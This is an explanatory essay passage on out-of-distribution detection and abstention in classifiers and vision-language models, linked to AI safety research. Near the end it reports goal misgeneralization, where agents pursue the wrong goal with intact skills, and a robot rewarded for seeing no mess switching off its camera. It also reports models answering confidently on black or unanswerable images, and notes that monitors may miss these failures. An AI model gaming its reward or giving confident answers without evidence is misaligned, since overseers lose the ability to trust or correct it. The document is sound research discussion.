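In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the methods themselves. They accept that someone may want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes does not contain the information needed to tell. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs needs only the features that separate the two. If an airplane shares some of a dog's features, the network may confidently label it a dog.

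A network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. A better distance formula could do little to help, because the features lacked the information needed to tell cats from dogs.

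Confidence-based scores have a different weakness because they measure doubt about which label is right, and familiar images can also cause such doubt. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several ImageNet classes, so more than one label is correct and confidence is low. Detectors separated these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. With familiar images as the positive class, confidence-based scores had an average FPR95 above 60% across 14 ImageNet networks.

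One remedy is to show the network some unfamiliar pictures during training, as Yang, Wang and colleagues did in 2021 with their unlabeled images. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of unfamiliar objects. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Zhang and colleagues had already found in OpenOOD that extra training pictures helped mainly when the test pictures were similar to them. The remedy can also reduce robustness. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, training a network to be uncertain about outside images lowered its accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than ten percentage points.

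This objection also applies to failure detection. If a network confidently labels an airplane a dog, a monitor that relies on the network's confidence will miss the error. Testing for errors instead of new classes is fairer to users, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

### 535 alarms

The earlier food-app calculation, again with illustrative numbers, can show what such error rates would mean in use. Of 10,000 images, 100 are unfamiliar. The detector still accepts 95% of the familiar images, but its FPR95 is now 60%, in line with Li and colleagues' average.

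| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,405 | 60 | 9,465 |
| Flagged | 495 | 40 | 535 |

Of the 535 alarms, 40 are correct, or about one in thirteen. Even a detector that caught all 100 unfamiliar images at the same threshold would raise 595 alarms, 495 of them false. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to catch every unfamiliar image while flagging only about 1% of the familiar ones.

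Failure detection changes the count, because flagging some of the 495 familiar images was correct if the classifier had mislabeled them. If the classifier is 76% accurate on familiar images, like the ImageNet network in OpenOOD, it mislabels about 2,360 of them. Even if all 495 flagged images were among these, roughly 1,860 wrong answers about familiar things would go undetected, compared with 60 about unfamiliar things. For this classifier, new classes are a minor source of error. If it were 99.9% accurate, it would mislabel only about ten familiar images, and new classes would cause most of the wrong answers. The two sources are equal when the error rate on familiar images is about 1%. A developer can measure that rate in advance, but can only guess how often unfamiliar things will appear. The comparison also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are.

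Whether 535 alarms are acceptable depends on who has to respond. A reviewer at a food app can look through 535 pictures and delete 40 selfies. A driver who had to take over at every alarm would find nothing unfamiliar on the road twelve times out of thirteen, and would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The detector would also miss sixty unfamiliar objects. Under the milder rule in the abstract of the 2021 survey, the car hands over control only when it detects something unfamiliar and cannot make a safe decision. That would spare the driver many of these interruptions, but the car would need a way to judge whether it can still act safely, which a new-class detector does not provide.

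## Vision-language models and the wider concerns of AI safety

The classifiers in those tests had a fixed list of classes and a training set that anyone could inspect. A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes. It learns from pairs of images and text, often hundreds of millions of them gathered from the web, and outsiders rarely know what the collection contains. Such a model has almost certainly seen selfies, and it is no longer obvious what would count as out-of-distribution for it or why it should refuse to answer.

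### A list that the user types

Most research on this question uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and training makes the vectors of a picture and its caption similar. A user can then make a classifier without further training by typing the names of some classes. CLIP picks the name whose vector is most similar to the picture's.

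In the 2024 survey, Miyai and colleagues concede that the older definitions fail for vision-language models. Because CLIP's knowledge is so broad, they no longer tie "OOD" to the model's training data or ability to generalize. They define an OOD image as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named.

The simplest score carries over from ordinary classifiers. If s_k is the similarity between the image and the name of class k, and τ is a small constant, then

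S(x) = 1 − max exp(s_k / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ),

where the maximum runs over the classes k and the sum over all classes j. As Zhang and colleagues observe, this is maximum softmax probability again. The example below uses invented similarities, τ = 0.01 and the earlier threshold of 0.10.

| Image and list of names | Similarities | Top class | S(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza; "pizza, sushi, salad" | 0.28, 0.22, 0.21 | pizza, 99.7% | 0.003 | accept |
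| Selfie; "pizza, sushi, salad" | 0.19, 0.17, 0.16 | pizza, 84% | 0.16 | reject |
| Selfie; "pizza, sushi, salad, person" | 0.19, 0.17, 0.16, 0.26 | person, 99.9% | 0.001 | accept |

The selfie stops being OOD once someone adds a matching label to the list. The 2021 argument still holds, but for a different reason. Every label on the first list is wrong for the selfie, and that is enough reason to reject it, whether or not the model was trained on similar pictures.

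The change also weakens the objection by Li and colleagues that a classifier trained on cats and dogs never learned what sets an airplane apart, since CLIP probably did learn this. Some newer detectors use this knowledge by adding the names of unwanted things to the list. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique, which should work best for unwanted inputs that resemble something the designer thought to name.

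Miyai and colleagues also report that research on several neighboring problems has become less active. They counted papers at leading venues, up to June 2024, that applied vision-language models to each problem. They found 13 on OOD detection and six on sensory anomaly detection, which looks for things like flaws in manufactured parts. Novelty detection and the nearly identical problem of semantic anomaly detection had two between them, and outlier detection had one. Open-set recognition, which splits the classes of one data set into known and unknown, had none because researchers now treat that setup as a harder form of OOD detection.

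The survey attributes the decline of novelty detection partly to its success, since scores on the usual one-class tests had reached about 99%. Outlier detection is used to clean large unlabeled datasets, which CLIP users seldom need. The paper counts are small and reflect what people chose to publish, and the survey acknowledges that harder datasets could revive some of the work.

### What remains unfamiliar

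Early results for large pretrained models were encouraging. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues compared three models of similar design on OpenOOD's ImageNet tests: a classifier trained only on ImageNet, CLIP with typed class names, and DINOv2, a Meta model that learned from unlabeled images and had a simple classifier trained on top. DINOv2 beat the ImageNet classifier on accuracy and on every detection test. CLIP was much better than the ImageNet classifier at detecting far-OOD images, even when the familiar images had changed in style, but its near-OOD results were mixed. The researchers thought it was too early to judge CLIP because most existing detectors did not work with it.

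Two benchmarks from 2026, neither of them Liu's, test what such models still fail to recognize. Luo and colleagues chose 560 concepts they expected to be difficult, including recent, fictional and culturally specific things, and objects carrying misleading text. They tested 37 CLIP-like models released between 2021 and 2025. For each model, they compared 2,000 ordinary pictures, such as digits and pets, with all the concept names and set a similarity threshold that only about 5% of those pictures exceeded. A model counted as recognizing a concept if the similarity between a picture of it and the right name was above the threshold.

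No model reached 80% on the full set of 30,752 images, or 60% on a harder subset of 14,285. Newer models were not reliably better. Those from 2025 averaged 72.5% on the full set, compared with 73.6% for those from 2022.

Part of the shortfall on the harder subset may come from mislabeled pictures. The subset consists of pictures that one CLIP model matched only weakly to their assigned concept. Web searches sometimes return pictures of the wrong thing, and selecting weak matches would tend to keep them. The benchmark also measures only recognition. A model that fails to recognize something might still be able to indicate that, but the benchmark doesn't test for this.

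*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "OOD" differently, for objects from common categories, such as people and vehicles, that are either marginal to the scene or in an unusual form. In Liu and coauthors' terms, these classes are familiar and the benchmark mostly tests robustness. Lin and colleagues chose this meaning because they consider category-based definitions untenable for models trained on the web, since nobody can verify that a category was missing from the training data. This is a fair objection to the 2021 definition, but it applies less to the version in which a user names the classes, because that version does not depend on what the training data contained.

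The models were asked questions such as "Does this image contain a bus?", and each question also appeared in the negative so that a habit of saying yes would not help. The hardest pairs of image and category were those that both CLIP and a second model, BLIP-2, had matched poorly. GPT-4o was right 91.95% of the time on ordinary pairs and 65.13% on the hardest ones, where guessing gives 50%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score on the hardest pairs from 63.54% to 73.45%, but lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary pairs to 78.13%. Some of the models tested use CLIP's image network, which probably makes their drop on the hardest pairs larger. All the models tested predate 2026.

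A user asking about a half-hidden bus would rather get a correct answer than a refusal. At 65% accuracy, though, a refusal starts to look attractive. The models could not refuse because they had to answer yes or no.

### Questions without a right answer

Many newer vision-language models reply in sentences, so they can decline without a separate detector. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested whether they do. Liu is ninth of the ten authors. They started from MMBench, an existing set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, threw out the questions that a language model could answer without seeing the picture, and spoiled the rest in three ways:

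- They removed the correct option (820 questions).
- They replaced the options with those of an unrelated question (919 questions).
- They paired the question with an unrelated picture (356 questions).

The first kind is another form of the selfie problem, because every listed answer is wrong. To get credit on the main measure, dual accuracy, a model must answer the original question correctly and withhold an answer to the spoiled one. It must do both for every rotation of the options, which makes lucky guesses rare. A model also gets credit if it names the correct answer that the researchers removed.

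The table gives results for questions with the correct option removed. The first column is accuracy on the original questions, with a prompt that asks for a letter. The other three are dual accuracy with no hint, with "None of the above" among the options, and with an instruction to choose that answer if all the others are wrong.

| Model | Unspoiled questions | No hint | Extra option | Instruction |
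|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 86.0% | 4.5% | 29.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 88.7% | 32.2% | 49.0% | 58.5% |
| InternVL2 40B | 91.1% | 43.5% | 55.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 45.6% | 57.8% | 59.3% |

LLaVA-OneVision beat GPT-4o on the ordinary questions but almost never declined to answer those altered to have no correct option. The results without a hint probably overstate the problem, since exam takers also pick the least bad option when they assume one must be right. The gap that remains when "None of the above" is available is harder to excuse, and for GPT-4o it was about 25 points.

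Unrelated pictures were easier for GPT-4o, which scored 65.2% without a hint, but LLaVA-OneVision scored only 2.5%. In the first round of experiments, instructions made most models better at declining unanswerable questions but worse at answering valid ones, much as a stricter threshold makes a detector reject more real food. Training on 10,000 extra examples, some of them unanswerable, helped more. It raised LLaVA-NeXT 34B's dual accuracy from 53.2% to 63.8% on questions with the correct option removed.

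The benchmark is still in use. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of abstention from November, includes it. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) makes the useful criticism that many tests in this area offer an explicit "unanswerable" option, so they show whether a model can judge if a question is answerable when prompted to, but not whether it would decline unprompted. That criticism applies to the last two columns of the table, but the no-hint column does test unprompted refusal, and its scores are the worst.

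### Driving without a picture

The 2021 survey's leading example of why refusal matters was a car that hands over control. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 vision-language models in that setting. The researchers asked the models questions about road scenes, using clean images, images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog, lens obstruction and camera failure, and a black image. They call the damaged images "OoD", although most are cases of covariate shift in the survey's terms. Liu is seventh of eight authors and Liang Pan is the corresponding author, so the study is weaker evidence of Liu's own position than the earlier papers are.

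The only sensible response to the black image is to decline to describe the traffic, but some models still answered as accurately as before. The figures below are for multiple-choice questions about how a particular vehicle or pedestrian was moving, where guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
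| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93.3% on the clean images. The questions stated which camera had seen the object and where in the frame it was, and a model can often guess the answer from that. GPT-4o may therefore have scored its 59% on clean images while making little use of them. The failure was common but not universal, since the other two models did lose accuracy.

The models could notice damage to an image when the question mentioned it. When questions referred to the snow or the camera crash, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, and Xie and colleagues found models replying that they could not determine the answer from such an image. The scoring counted those replies as errors. But a driver whose car has a dead camera needs to be told that, so this kind of benchmark can penalize behavior that its designers hope to encourage.

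*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested eight models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 240 simulated indoor scenes in which one piece of furniture partly or almost entirely hid another. Once less than 5% of an object was visible, the right answer to most questions about it was "Cannot determine". The models became only slightly and inconsistently more likely to decline to answer as the object disappeared. Some could pick out a more useful camera angle when asked, but did not recognize that they needed one. Newer models are now in use and may do better.

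A hidden armchair is a familiar object, so a detector of new classes would not flag it. The experiments support the general claim that a trustworthy system must sometimes refuse to answer. They also show that unfamiliar content is only one reason to refuse. Others are missing evidence and badly posed questions.

### What the safety papers say

Liu and coauthors connect OOD detection with AI safety mainly through citations. The first sentence of later versions of the 2021 survey cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2016 work on maximum softmax probability, is the first author of the last two and a coauthor of the first OpenOOD paper. In the OpenOOD version 1.5 paper, Zhang and colleagues call OOD detection "an important topic for machine learning safety" and suggest using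 it to catch "unknown unknowns".

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes five ways a learning system could cause accidents, one of which is distributional shift. Its running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot learned its job in a factory, it might use harsh chemicals in an office, or meet its first pet there and try to wash it with soap. Amodei and colleagues, like Liu and coauthors, worry about systems that are confident when they are wrong. The paper suggests that a system in doubt could ask a person, but adds that there may be no time to ask, which is the difficulty with handing control of a moving car back to its driver.

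The same paper treats a wrong objective as a separate problem. If designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, for example, it may learn to switch off its camera. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. It places anomaly detection under monitoring, which is meant to warn operators of hazards, and has a separate section on alignment, the problem of making systems pursue the right goals. The works the survey cites therefore treat OOD detection as only one part of AI safety.

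In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues write that full-spectrum detection matters for "human-model alignment". They mean agreement with people about categories, as with the blurry dog, not about goals. The citation of *X-Risk Analysis*, which proposes a way to assess how research affects existential risk, supports a sentence about rejecting unknown examples. It is not evidence of what Liu thinks about threats to human survival.

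### A coin in the wrong place

An OOD detector can prompt a handover when an input is unfamiliar. But the robot that switches off its camera may do so in the office where it was trained, with no unfamiliar input to trigger the detector. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. This failure is a better test of how far detection can help because it involves a distribution shift.

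The best-known case is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained an agent to play a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skillfully as before. It had learned to go to the end of the level, and nothing in its training had distinguished that goal from getting the coin.

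A detector would probably not have helped. The coin, the obstacles and the agent were all familiar, so by the survey's rule for ordinary image classification there was no new content to reject. The game generates its levels automatically, so every test level has a new layout, and a detector sensitive to layout would raise constant false alarms. A monitor for low confidence would probably miss the problem too, since the agent was good at what it was doing. A designer who knew that the coin's position mattered could build a detector for it, but could just as easily move the coin around during training. Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels reduced the failure.

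*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, describes a case more favorable to detection. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept losing points. Long runs of lost points would have been unusual in training with an expert, so a monitor that tracked the score might have stopped the agent early. But the agent would still have had the wrong goal, and someone would have had to work out what it had learned and retrain it.

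Zhang and colleagues warn that adding a detector gives attackers another part of the system to target, and that small, deliberate changes to an input can easily defeat existing methods. Someone could alter a selfie so that the system accepts it as pizza, or alter ordinary food photographs so that they trigger more false alarms than the reviewer can handle. Some methods also create a privacy risk. The nearest-neighbor detector has to store representations of its training images, which in a hospital would be patients' X-rays.
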